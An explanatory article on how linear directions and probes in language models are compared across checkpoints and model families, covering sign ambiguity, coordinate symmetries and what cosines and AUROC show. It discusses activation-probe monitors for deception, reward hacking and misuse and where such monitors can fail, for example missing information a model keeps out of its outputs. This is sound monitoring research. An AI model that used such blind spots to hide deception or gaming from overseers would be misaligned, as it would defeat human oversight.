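# Identifiability and sign ambiguity when comparing safety-relevant directions across models and checkpoints

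## Directions in language models and how monitors compare them

A direction in a language model is an arrow in the space of the model's internal numbers along which some property of the text varies. For example, true statements may lie towards one end and false ones towards the other. Researchers have found directions that track truth, refusal, harmfulness and deception, and safety teams build monitors that use them. When the developer releases a new version of the model, whoever runs the monitor has to decide whether the old direction still works and whether a direction measured on the new model is the same one. Both judgements depend on how precisely the data determine a direction. Often the data don't determine everything about it, such as which end of the arrow means "true", so two measurements of an unchanged model can disagree.

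### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The number of entries in this vector, called the width, varies between models. It is 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, 5,120 in Qwen2.5-14B and 3,584 in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Tsatsos (2026) studied these three models, among others, in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Each layer adds its output to the vector it received, and the running sum is called the residual stream.

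Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so a prompt of twenty tokens yields 640 activations. To extract one direction, researchers must first choose a layer and token positions. Tsatsos picked a layer by its accuracy on training prompts and averaged the last eight tokens, while other researchers take only the final token. The choice matters because directions taken at different layers or positions do not measure the same thing.

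### Three ways to obtain a direction

The simplest recipe needs two labelled sets of texts. Run the model on true statements and on false ones, average the activations in each set, and subtract one average from the other:

v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the mean activation of the true statements and μ⁻ is the mean activation of the false ones. The mean-difference direction is v rescaled to length one. The labels determine its sign, because it points from the false mean to the true mean.

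A linear probe is a classifier that scores an activation x as w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights and b is an offset. Training, usually by logistic regression, adjusts w and b until positive examples tend to score high and negative ones low. The direction of w can differ from the mean difference. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain why with a hypothetical case in which truth lies along one direction and an unrelated feature, which varies among the statements, lies along another that is not orthogonal to it. Logistic regression tilts w to cancel the unrelated feature, because this separates the two classes more widely, while the mean difference stays on the truth direction. In their experiments, the two kinds of probe classified about equally well, but the mean differences had more causal influence on the model's output.

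The remaining method uses no labels. It finds the direction in which the activations vary most. If the activations are the rows of a matrix X, with the average row subtracted from each, this direction is the unit vector v that makes Xv longest. It is the leading right singular vector in the singular value decomposition (SVD) of X, and the first principal component in principal component analysis (PCA). In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements separated visibly along the top two components, but they had written their datasets to vary in little except truth. On more varied texts, the leading component may well track topic or length. The method also doesn't determine the sign of v, because Xv and X(−v) are equally long.

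### Truth, refusal and deception

Marks and Tegmark's 2023 study is the usual starting point for the truth direction. Earlier groups had already trained truth probes, but some failed even on statements containing "not". In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction mediates refusal in chat models. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises that result and later work that complicates it. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that mediate refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from the one for refusal. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues showed that linear probes trained on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions also detect strategic deception absent from their training data, as Jayabahu (2026) recounts in *The Truth Was Never Gone*.

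By 2026 such probes were being used in products. Google DeepMind runs them in user-facing versions of Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. A probe adds almost no cost because it uses activations the model has already computed. Their best probe matched a monitor built from a second language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The system can intervene when a probe's score crosses a threshold. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect, in real time, when an agent is gaming the scoring of its task. The research group FAR.AI reports in *SynthDeception* (2026) that probes can beat monitors that see only an agent's actions at detecting deception and sabotage in test environments. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, presents an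 open-source library that runs probes while a model generates and can stop a response before the next token. Adoption is still uneven, which *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) attributes to the difficulty of distinguishing defensive from offensive security work, the difficulty of raising an alarm at the right moment, and the overhead of scoring every token.

Each of these monitors is specific to one model, and models are replaced quickly. Each of the four base models in Tsatsos's study had at least two successors within months. Refitting a probe for each successor requires labelled prompts, either newly collected or kept from the earlier fit.

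### Cosine similarity and AUROC

Two numbers carry most comparisons. The cosine similarity of vectors u and v is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Reversing one vector changes the cosine's sign but not its size. In high dimensions, even a modest cosine is far from chance, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size. The chance level is higher in practice because real activations are less evenly spread, with a few coordinates that take very large values. A cosine also measures an angle only if both vectors are written in the same coordinate system. Tsatsos states this condition explicitly, but many researchers assume it when they compare directions.

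Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, report a cosine whose sign can mislead. For five traits in two models, they computed a mean difference and a first principal component from the same fifty pairs of prompts. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to +0.32. They interpreted the cosine of −0.54, for sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, as two vectors pointing in nearly opposite directions. But PCA does not determine a component's sign, so unless they oriented the component by a further rule, the same calculation could have given +0.54. The absolute value shows that the two lines are about 57° apart, which is a large disagreement for two summaries of the same data.

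AUROC measures how well a score ranks examples. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counted as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5; the deception probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reached 0.96 to 0.999. Take two positives with scores 3 and 1, and two negatives with scores 1 and 0. Of the four possible pairs the positive wins three and ties one, so the AUROC is 3.5/4 = 0.875. Now multiply every score by −1. Each win becomes a loss, the tie remains a tie, and the AUROC falls to 0.5/4 = 0.125. The same bookkeeping works for any score s:

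AUROC(−s) = P(s⁺ < s⁻) + ½P(s⁺ = s⁻) = 1 − AUROC(s)

where s⁺ and s⁻ are the scores of a random positive and a random negative. Reversing a score therefore turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a. A probe at 0.02 ranks examples almost perfectly, in the wrong order, and as Jayabahu stresses, such a reading does not show that the information has gone. The uninformative value is 0.5.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the offset b and the choice of threshold don't affect it, but a deployed filter depends on both. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one test set and found that it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another.

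### Four comparisons

A frozen probe keeps w and b from the old model. The monitor applies it to activations from the new model and measures AUROC on labelled prompts. A refitted probe is trained on the new model and shows how well a probe could do there. Tsatsos tested both kinds on four base models and their successors, and the frozen probes lost very little accuracy.

**The angle between old and new directions.** The monitor extracts a direction from each model by the same method and computes the cosine of the angle between them. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) did this for checkpoints (saved states of the model) from the training run of OLMo-3-7B. For traits such as "evil" and "sycophantic", the cosine with the direction at the end of pretraining rose from about 0.3 at the earliest usable checkpoint. A cosine of 0.3 corresponds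 to an angle of more than 70°, yet the early directions could already steer the finished model.

A cosine of this kind needs a baseline, because changing only the prompts also changes the direction. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared refusal directions between base and post-trained versions of three models and checked each direction's stability by resampling. Most of the resampled cosines stayed above 0.9, but in the early and middle layers of post-trained Qwen3-8B they fell to between 0.7 and 0.8. At those layers, a cosine of 0.75 between two versions of the model would be weak evidence that anything had changed.

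Researchers also handle the sign differently. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) measures drift during fine-tuning by the absolute value of the cosine, so a cosine of −0.95 would count as hardly any movement. This is appropriate if the sign is arbitrary, but it hides a near-complete reversal if labels have fixed the sign.

**The average projection over checkpoints.** This comparison fixes a direction d once, before fine-tuning begins, and follows the model along it. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, used it to watch for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model behave badly elsewhere. They took mean-difference directions for seven traits, among them honesty, power-seeking and sycophancy. Every ten training steps they ran the same 115 neutral prompts,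 averaged the activations into a vector h̄⁽ᵏ⁾ for checkpoint k, and computed the drift along each direction:

Δs⁽ᵏ⁾ = h̄⁽ᵏ⁾·d − h̄⁽⁰⁾·d

The prompts need no labels, so the method takes little work. The drift was divided by the length of the starting activation before models were compared, because that length differed between models by a factor of about eighty. If the sign of d were reversed, a loss of honesty would appear on the chart as a gain.

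**A direction carried to another model family.** If the replacement model comes from a different developer, its width may differ, and then w·x is undefined. Equal widths do not help much. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-4-E4B both have 2,560 coordinates, but the seventh coordinate of one has no reason to correspond to the seventh of the other. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) moved probes among six models from four families. For each pair, they ran 600 ordinary sentences through both models, computed the rotation that best aligns one set of activations with the other (orthogonal Procrustes), and applied it to the probe. They recommend this mainly when the original labelled texts are gone or off limits, because otherwise training a new probe takes little effort and usually works better.

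### Direction, axis and subspace

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the evidence determines it. Usually the evidence determines it only in part, so it is useful to ask how much remains undetermined. *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning* (2022) formalizes this by saying that a method identifies the true variables up to a set A of transformations if what it learns differs from the truth by some member of A. When A contains only reorderings, for example, the method finds the right variables but not their numbering. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) expresses the same idea by grouping equivalent candidates into classes. The evidence then determines the class but not which candidate within it is correct.

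Suppose each activation is a point in a plane, with true statements clustered around (2, 1) and false ones around (−2, −1). If the statements are labeled, subtracting the false mean from the true mean gives a direction that points from the false cluster to the true one. Without labels, PCA will still find the line through the two clusters, but the points alone don't determine which cluster is true, so the direction is identifiable only up to sign.

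If a single round cloud replaces the two clumps, no line through it is longer than any other. PCA software will still return two perpendicular arrows, and on a slightly different sample it may return a pair turned by 40°. Comparing the first arrow of each pair then gives a cosine of 0.77, which looks like drift although the underlying cloud has not changed. If the sheet is a plane inside a 4,096-dimensional space, the evidence determines that two-dimensional subspace, but the arrows inside it are identifiable only up to rotation and reflection.

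Researchers do not always distinguish directions from axes. Venkatesh and Kurapath treat v and cv as the same direction for any non-zero c, including negative c, so their "direction" is an axis. Models also may not share a coordinate system. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, point out that two models can produce identical outputs from differently arranged internal coordinates. A probe then has to change with the coordinates to keep its scores the same.

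Some reversals are real, so it would be a mistake to discard signs and angles altogether. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated into true and false along opposite directions, whereas in the 70B model they separated along a common direction. Because the labels were known in both cases, the sign carried information about the models that an absolute cosine would have discarded. Anyone running a monitor has to distinguish real reversals from arbitrary ones, which means knowing which of the four comparisons remain valid under an arbitrary sign, a rotation within a subspace, or a change of coordinates.

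## Which changes of coordinates leave a model the same

Suppose an engineer edits a trained network so that one layer outputs Ah instead of h, where A is an invertible matrix, and replaces the next layer's weights W with WA⁻¹. The next layer then computes WA⁻¹Ah, which equals the original Wh, so the network gives the same output for every input. But the activations at the edited layer are different, and so are the directions a researcher would extract from them. A difference between two models' directions may therefore reflect only a choice of coordinates. Which matrices A work depends on what the network computes between the two layers. In a transformer, the residual stream can be rotated in this way but not stretched unevenly, while the vectors inside an attention head can be both rotated and stretched unevenly.

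### Rotating the residual stream

In most current language models, each layer starts by normalising what it reads from the residual stream. The usual method, RMSNorm, divides a vector h of width d by the root mean square of its entries:

RMSNorm(h) = h / (‖h‖/√d)

An orthogonal matrix R (a rotation or a reflection) doesn't change the length of h, so normalising Rh gives the same result as normalising h and then applying R. *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training methods, shows in five steps how this fact yields a symmetry of the whole transformer. The symmetry comes from earlier work on quantization (storing weights at lower precision).

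1. Replace the embedding e of every token by Re. The residual stream now starts as Rh.
2. The first layer normalises Rh and gets Ru, where u is what it used to get.
3. Replace every matrix W that reads from the stream by WRᵀ. These are the query, key and value matrices of attention and the first matrix of the feed-forward block. Since WRᵀRu = Wu, everything inside the layer is as before.
4. Replace every matrix M that writes back to the stream by RM. Where the layer used to add Ma, it now adds RMa, and the stream becomes Rh + RMa = R(h + Ma).
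5. Repeat for all layers, and replace the final output matrix U by URᵀ. The scores for the next token, called logits, come out unchanged.

The addition in step 4 forces every layer to use the same R. If one layer wrote its output with a different rotation S, the sum Rh + SMa would not be a rotated copy of the original sum h + Ma.

Real RMSNorm layers also multiply each coordinate by a learned scale after dividing. This is the same as multiplying by a diagonal matrix diag(g), which does not commute with a rotation. But a weight matrix W always comes next, so the engineer can first replace W by W·diag(g), drop the scales, and then rotate. Gong and colleagues checked the construction on a randomly initialised transformer with about a million parameters by measuring the largest change in its next-token probabilities. One shared rotation produced essentially no change, swapping RMSNorm for the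 older LayerNorm produced a very small change, and giving each matrix its own random rotation produced a much larger one.

A stretch such as A = diag(2, ½) changes the model because the result depends on whether the stretch comes before or after the normalisation. Normalising the vector (3, 4) and then stretching it gives (1.70, 0.57). Stretching first and then normalising gives (1.34, 0.45), which is 21% shorter. The shortfall varies with the vector (it is 39% for (4, 3)), so no fixed matrix later in the model can correct it. Multiplying the whole stream by one positive number leaves the model the same, because the normalisation divides that number out. This is a good reason to divide drift by activation length before comparing models, as Nghiem and colleagues did.

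A reflection can reverse the sign of a model's truth direction without changing the model's outputs. Let v be the truth direction, computed as a labelled mean difference and scaled to length one, and let R = I − 2vvᵀ. Applying R reverses each activation's component along v and leaves the rest unchanged. In the reflected model, the same calculation gives −v. Both directions point from false to true in their own model, yet their cosine is −1. A frozen probe with weights v would rank the reflected model's statements in the reverse of the order it gave for the original model. Labels therefore determine the sign within each model but don't align the two coordinate systems.

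### Query and key vectors

Inside attention, each head computes a query vector q for the current token and a key vector k for every token it can attend to. Only the dot product of the two affects the result. Multiply all queries by an invertible matrix Λ and all keys by its inverse transpose Λ⁻ᵀ, and the dot product stays the same:

(Λq)ᵀ(Λ⁻ᵀk) = qᵀΛᵀΛ⁻ᵀk = qᵀk

Ordinary dot-product attention does not normalise queries or keys, so Λ can stretch them as well as rotate them. Angles and lengths measured among queries or keys therefore depend on which of many equivalent sets of weights the developer has. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude that these measurements are not properties of the function the model computes.

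Many models also use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which groups the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. Λ must then commute with all these rotations. Yao and colleagues show that this leaves one rotation and one scale for each pair, so a head with 128 coordinates has 64 pairs and 128 free numbers. Because the pairs can be scaled by different amounts, cosines still change.

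This has a practical side. KeyDiff, a method for saving memory on long texts, discards stored keys according to their cosine similarity to one another. Yao and colleagues point out that two sets of weights can compute the same function and still lead KeyDiff to discard different tokens. They don't dispute that the method works well, only the geometric explanation of why it does. They also give a distance that avoids the problem:

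d(k₁, k₂)² = (k₁ − k₂)ᵀ Ω (k₁ − k₂)

Here Ω is the average of qqᵀ over the queries that occur. The squared distance d² equals the mean squared change in the attention score when one key replaces the other, and Λ cancels out of d².

### Equal outputs and the final layer

These symmetries start from one model and produce equivalent copies. A comparison of two separately trained models needs the converse: if their outputs agree, must their activations be related by a matrix? Lee and Kondor prove that they must at the final layer, under stated conditions. Let h(x) and h*(x) be the two models' final activations for an input x, both of width d, and let U and U* be their output matrices. Assume that

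- the output scores are equal, Uh(x) = U*h*(x), for every input x in some set;
- the activations h(x) on that set span all d dimensions;
- both output matrices have rank d.

Then there is exactly one invertible matrix A with h*(x) = Ah(x) for every x in the set, and U* = UA⁻¹.

Let L be the square matrix formed from d linearly independent rows of U, and let V be the matrix formed from the corresponding rows of U*. Because the scores are equal, Vh*(x) = Lh(x). Together with the spanning assumption, this implies that V, like L, is invertible, so h*(x) = V⁻¹Lh(x) and A = V⁻¹L. A is unique because a linear map is determined by its values on a spanning set.

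Without the rank condition, some direction in the activations would have no effect on the scores, and the second model's activations could take any values along it. Without the spanning condition, A would be undetermined outside the subspace that the activations occupy. Language models output probabilities, which don't change when the same constant is added to every logit. Lee and Kondor show that a single matrix still relates the activations, given a slightly stronger condition on the output rows. If the output layer has offsets, the relation can include a shift, h* = Ah + t.

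RMSNorm transformers allow fewer changes of coordinates. Once the learned scales are folded into the output matrix, every vector that reaches that matrix has length √d in both models. A must therefore preserve the length of all these vectors, and if the inputs are varied enough, only rotations and reflections do.

The theorem covers only the final layer. Many safety probes read earlier layers, where activations still pass through the nonlinear rest of the network before reaching the output. Lee and Kondor leave open whether the result extends to those layers, although they did transfer safety probes between model families with mixed success.

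Models being compared often have different widths, such as 4,096 and 5,120, which the theorem excludes. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) remove both this restriction and the spanning condition in *All or None*. They write the probability of a next token y after a text x as proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where f(x) is the final activation and g(y) is the token's output vector. Only the part of f(x) inside a certain subspace affects the probabilities. Two models with the same vocabulary have the same next-token probabilities exactly when these subspaces have the same dimension and invertible linear maps relate the parts of the activations and output vectors that affect the probabilities. The activations may differ in any way outside the subspace, including non-linearly.

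In some models, a linear probe on the activation for a text s alone can reproduce how the model would divide its probability between "yes" and "no" if s were followed by a question, for example "Is the text written in English?" Marconato and colleagues prove that, when the probe reads only from the subspace that affects the output, either all models with the same next-token probabilities have this property or none do. The probe's weights will generally differ from model to model.

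The theorem guarantees less about parallel vectors. In many models, the difference between the output vectors of "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those of "lucky" and "luckiest". In an equivalent model, only the components of these differences inside the relevant subspace are guaranteed to be parallel.

The theorem covers a probe for how a model would answer "Is this statement true?" A deception monitor is a harder case because it is meant to detect information that the model may keep out of its answers. If that information has no effect on the next token, it lies outside the subspace at the final layer, and a second model with identical outputs may represent it differently or not at all.

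### Models that only roughly agree

Separately trained models never have exactly equal outputs. Marconato and colleagues explain that no amount of capacity or data would make a model of this form match the true distribution of text exactly, because it assigns some probability to every possible string, and many strings never occur in real text.

Lee and Kondor prove an approximate version of their theorem. If the logits of the two models differ by at most ε (as a root mean square over inputs), then some matrix maps one set of final activations onto the other with an error of at most ε/σ₀, where σ₀ is a lower bound on the smallest singular value of the second model's output matrix. With ε = 0.1 and σ₀ = 0.5, the error is at most 0.2. If the output matrix maps some direction nearly to zero, σ₀ is small and the guarantee is weak.

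The condition on logits is strict because it counts unlikely tokens as much as likely ones. Researchers usually measure agreement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which weights each token by its probability, and the result does not hold for this measure. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) construct pairs of models whose KL divergence is arbitrarily small, but no linear map relates their activations. They start from a model in which each input's activation lies closest to the output vector of one token, and build a second model by shuffling the output vectors and moving the activations along with them. Each input still has the same most likely token, but the next most likely tokens are different. Then they lengthen all the output vectors in both models. Both models now assign nearly all the probability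 to the same token, so the divergence goes to zero, while the activations stay where they were. The two models' logits for the unlikely tokens move further apart, so the example does not contradict Lee and Kondor.

So two models can both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible training loss and still have unrelated activations. Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Some pairs of classifiers performed about equally well but had substantially different representations.

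They also define a stricter distance between models, based on how log-probabilities vary across inputs and tokens. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the width, so the bound gets looser as models get wider. In their synthetic experiments, however, wider networks were closer by this distance and had more similar representations, so the bound may be pessimistic for large models. For a monitor, similar benchmark scores, or even similar next-token probabilities, are not enough to infer that a linear map relates two models, so somebody has to fit the map and measure how well it works.

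### How mean differences and probes transform

Suppose that such a map exists, so that each activation h in one model corresponds to h′ = Ah + t in the other. The shift t cancels when one class mean is subtracted from the other, so the mean difference v becomes

v′ = (Aμ⁺ + t) − (Aμ⁻ + t) = Av

A probe follows a different law. To give every input the same score as before, its weights have to undo A:

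w′ = A⁻ᵀw, with b′ = b − w′·t

Then w′·h′ + b′ = w·h + b for every input, and the AUROC is the same as well. Putting the two laws together gives

w′·v′ = (A⁻ᵀw)·(Av) = w·v

The number w·v is the gap between the probe's average scores on the two classes, so it does not depend on the coordinates.

A small example shows how far cosines can move. Take A = diag(2, ½) and two mean differences, (1, 1) and (1, −1). They are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. In the new coordinates they become (2, ½) and (2, −½), with cosine

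(4 − ¼) / (4 + ¼) = 3.75/4.25 ≈ 0.88

The angle between them has shrunk from 90° to 28°. If the original arrows are instead the weights of two probes, they become (½, 2) and (½, −2), with a cosine of −0.88. A researcher would be wrong to read the 28° angle as "nearly the same feature" or the −0.88 cosine as "nearly opposite features", since each probe still gives each input the same score as before.

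The cosine between a probe's weights and a mean difference can also change with the coordinates. If both vectors are (1, 1), their cosine is 1. After the change of coordinates, the mean difference is (2, ½), the weights are (½, 2), and the cosine is 2/4.25 ≈ 0.47. Software stores both as lists of d numbers, so it doesn't warn users who mix them. Rotations don't cause this problem, because A⁻ᵀ = A when A is orthogonal, so both kinds of vector transform the same way. Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, the only rule for converting probe weights into activation vectors that is consistent with all invertible maps sends everything to zero. Any other conversion requires first agreeing on how to measure angles.

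A frozen probe's weights stay the same, so they do not follow the transformation law. If the weights are (1, 1), the change of coordinates turns the probe's score from h₁ + h₂ into 2h₁ + ½h₂, and its ranking of the examples may well get worse. Refitting helps, but a refitted probe does not always have weights A⁻ᵀw. Researchers usually add a penalty on the length of w, and Yao and colleagues note that with the common squared-length penalty, the fit follows the law only for rotations, reflections and shifts. PCA also depends on the choice of coordinates. If the activations have standard deviation 1 along the first coordinate and 3 along the second, the leading component is the second coordinate. After multiplication by diag(2, ½), the standard deviations are 2 and 1.5, and the leading component is the first.

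### What a claim has to specify

Yao and colleagues turn these observations into a rule for reporting results. A claim about a representation should name four things:

- the object, such as a displacement with a length, a line, a subspace or a set of probe weights;
- the procedure that produces it from activations;
- the property asserted of it, such as "the cosine is above 0.9";
- the group of transformations under which two representations count as the same.

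Applying a coordinate change from the group to the activations and then running the procedure must give the same result as running the procedure first and then applying the change to the object it returns. The asserted property must not change under the group, and the group must include every symmetry the architecture has at the place where the researcher reads the activations. This last condition rules out claims about angles among keys.

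Even within a single study, the object being studied can change without notice. Arditi and colleagues' work on refusal, which Yao and colleagues cite, uses one mean difference in two ways. The vector's length matters in one use, while only the line it spans matters in the other. Both uses are valid, but they are not quite evidence about the same object.

Three groups of coordinate changes cover most cases. Affine maps have the form h′ = Ah + t, where A is any invertible matrix. Similarities are affine maps limited to rotations, reflections, shifts and one common scale. Isometries are similarities without the scaling. The table gives a selection from the audit by Yao and colleagues and the probe score from the calculation above. Canonical correlation, which appears in one row, measures how strongly the best-matched linear combinations of two sets of activations correlate.

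| Quantity | Affine maps | Similarities | Isometries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe score, if w and b follow their law | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Dimension of a subspace, or of the overlap of two | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Canonical correlation | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Cosine between two directions | changes | unchanged | unchanged |
| Choice of leading principal subspace | changes | unchanged | unchanged |
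| Length of a mean difference | changes | changes | unchanged |
| Distance between two activations | changes | changes | unchanged |

One step of an analysis can remove an invariance that another step has. Canonical correlations stay the same under any affine change of coordinates, but a popular variant called SVCCA lacks this invariance because it first discards low-variance directions, and stretching the space can change which directions those are.

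The row for cosines applies only when both directions belong to the same model, because a rotation then turns both and preserves the cosine between them. If one direction, v, comes from the old model and the other is its counterpart, Rv, in a rotated copy, their cosine can be anything from −1 to 1. For a random rotation in a wide model, it is typically near the chance level. The angle between a model's truth and refusal directions can therefore be compared with the same angle in another model if rotation is the only difference between them. Comparing one model's truth direction directly with the other's requires an estimate of R first.

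Choosing too large a group can make a claim uninformative. Yao and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Kornblith and colleagues that a measure unaffected by any invertible map cannot be used to distinguish between models when the width is at least the number of inputs and neither set of activations has linear dependencies. For example, with 500 prompts and a width of 4,096, a matrix can map one model's activations exactly onto those of an unrelated model.

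### Cosines that change while predictions do not

*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) applies the edit described at the start of this section to two small image classifiers that Cain trained. Cain multiplied the activations before the last layer by an invertible matrix D and multiplied that layer's weights by D⁻¹. One classifier was a two-layer network for the Digits dataset of handwritten numerals, and the other was a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 that reached 68% accuracy.

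In both cases every prediction stayed the same, and the logits moved by about 0.00001, which is rounding error. The cosine between the activations of two images changed by an average of 0.13 for Digits and 0.05 for CIFAR-10. Cain also listed each image's ten nearest neighbours by cosine before and after the change. The overlap between the two lists, the number of images in both divided by the number in either, averaged 0.72 in both experiments. This suggests that one or two of the ten neighbours were replaced, since two lists of ten that share eight images have an overlap of 8/12, or 0.67. Cain instead reads the 0.72 as 28% of the neighbours changing.

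Algebra already shows that the cosines could change, so the experiments mainly show by how much, which depends on how strongly the chosen D stretches the coordinates. The experiments also concern the input to a plain linear layer. Applying such a D to the residual stream of an RMSNorm transformer would not leave the model the same, and the figures of 0.13 and 0.05 do not estimate how much two trained language models differ.

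Cain describes the effect as a change in how angles are measured. The dot product of Du and Dv is uᵀGv, where G = DᵀD, so computing an ordinary cosine after the edit is the same as keeping the old coordinates and using G to define angles. If D = diag(2, ½), then G = diag(4, ¼), which gives the first coordinate sixteen times the weight of the second.

One solution is to choose G by a fixed rule, such as whitening. Whitening multiplies the activations by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is their covariance matrix, so that they vary equally in every direction. Hong (2026) proves in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* that whitening the final activation leaves all token probabilities unchanged if the output matrix is adjusted to match. If two models' activations are related by an invertible matrix and both are whitened on the same texts, only a rotation or reflection remains between them,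 so the cosine between two directions is again the same in both models. But the cosines now depend on the choice of texts. Whitening can also make related directions look unrelated. Golechha and colleagues (2025), cited by Yao and colleagues, argued that whitening can itself produce near-perpendicular directions, as can high dimension alone.

### Does training fix the coordinates?

Yao and colleagues argue that a quantity that differs between equivalent sets of weights describes those weights and the training run that produced them. They accept the practical objection that training returns one particular set of weights, and that nobody is going to rotate the deployed model, whose activations have definite angles between them. But they say that anyone who wants to draw a broader conclusion from the quantity has to show that it is stable across random seeds and training runs, which researchers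 rarely do.

A stronger version of the objection is that training makes some coordinates different from others. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) summarises findings by Elhage and colleagues (2023) and van Nierop (2024). They found that the residual stream has no preferred rotation before training, but that after training, particular coordinates have statistics unlike the rest, so the axes are no longer interchangeable with rotated ones.

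Optimisers are a plausible cause. Adam, the standard optimiser, rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately. SignGD, a simplified relative, keeps only the sign of each coordinate. Gong and colleagues note that both methods measure the size of a step in a way that is not invariant under rotation. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 1). SignGD steps along (1, 1). In a copy of the model rotated by 45°, the gradient is (1.41, 2.83), and SignGD again steps along (1, 1). The copy would have had to step along (0, 1.41) to remain a rotation of the original. The two models computed the same function before the step but may not afterwards, whereas plain gradient descent would have kept the second a rotated copy of the first.

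There is indirect evidence that training favours some equivalent models over others. Marconato and colleagues observe that PCA plots of real models often show parallel vectors across the whole space, although equal outputs guarantee parallelism only within a subspace. Large distortions outside that subspace would dominate the plots without affecting the output. The plots don't show them, so any distortions must be small. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the training algorithm or the architecture may keep them small.

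Even with preferred axes, coordinates may not match between runs. Reordering the coordinates or reversing their signs changes neither the measure of step size behind SignGD nor the distribution of ordinary random starting weights. So if two runs start from independent random weights, an unusual coordinate might be number 7 in one and number 2,103 in the other, with the opposite sign. Preferred axes would greatly reduce the ambiguity, from an unknown rotation to an unknown ordering and unknown signs.

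Guda proposes defining a reference direction by its content, using the output vector of the token that the model is about to predict for each prompt. Rotating the model rotates this vector with everything else, so the angles between it and the activations stay the same. In eighteen models from six families, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, Guda found the same arrangement around this vector. A narrow region lies close to the predicted token, with fewer than twenty effective dimensions on prompts that call for a one-token answer, and a much larger remainder grows with the width of the model. This agreement is closer to what Yao and colleagues ask for than a single measurement is, although comparing eighteen different models is not the same as comparing repeated training runs of one model from different seeds.

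The practitioner's objection is strongest when the second model starts from the first model's weights, as a fine-tuned version does. The two models then start in the same coordinates, so any rotation between them must come from the further training.

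## Why one dataset or behaviour allows many directions

Even in one model with fixed coordinates, a set of labelled texts can leave most of a probe's weights undetermined. Suppose a researcher runs fifty true and fifty false statements through Llama-3.1-8B and fits a linear probe with weight vector w. The probe has 4,096 weights, but there are only 100 activation vectors. If a vector u is perpendicular to all of them, replacing w with w + u does not change any score on the 100 statements. Such vectors form a subspace of at least 3,996 dimensions. On a new statement with activation x, u·x will usually not be zero, so the two probes can disagree.

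Having more weights than activations also makes a perfect fit easy. If the 100 activations are linearly independent, some probe separates them without error even if the researcher labels them by tossing a coin. A perfect score on the training statements is therefore no evidence that the probe measures truth.

### How the penalty chooses

Researchers get a single answer by penalising long weight vectors. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, minimise

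loss(w, b) + (α/2)‖w‖²

where the loss is the usual classification error measure of logistic regression and α sets the strength of the penalty. Adding u would lengthen w without lowering the loss, so the best w contains none of it. The answer is now unique, but the penalty supplied the missing information. Its strength matters too. Mehrafarin and Konstas tried eight values of α, from 0.0001 to 1,000, and kept the one with the best AUROC on held-out questions.

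More data reduces the influence of the penalty, but the mean difference and the probe still estimate different vectors. The mean difference is Δμ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. If the activations in both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance Σ, the linear probe with the highest AUROC has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹Δμ. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions with little noise.

For example, let Σ = diag(1, 0.01) and Δμ = (1, 0.1). The second coordinate differs between the classes by only a tenth as much as the first, but its noise is also a tenth as large, so the two are equally informative. The covariance-adjusted weights are

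Σ⁻¹Δμ = (1/1, 0.1/0.01) = (1, 10)

and their cosine with Δμ is

(1·1 + 0.1·10) / (√1.01 · √101) = 2/10.1 ≈ 0.20

so the two vectors lie about 79° apart. The mean difference ranks examples with an AUROC of 0.76, and the adjusted weights reach 0.84.

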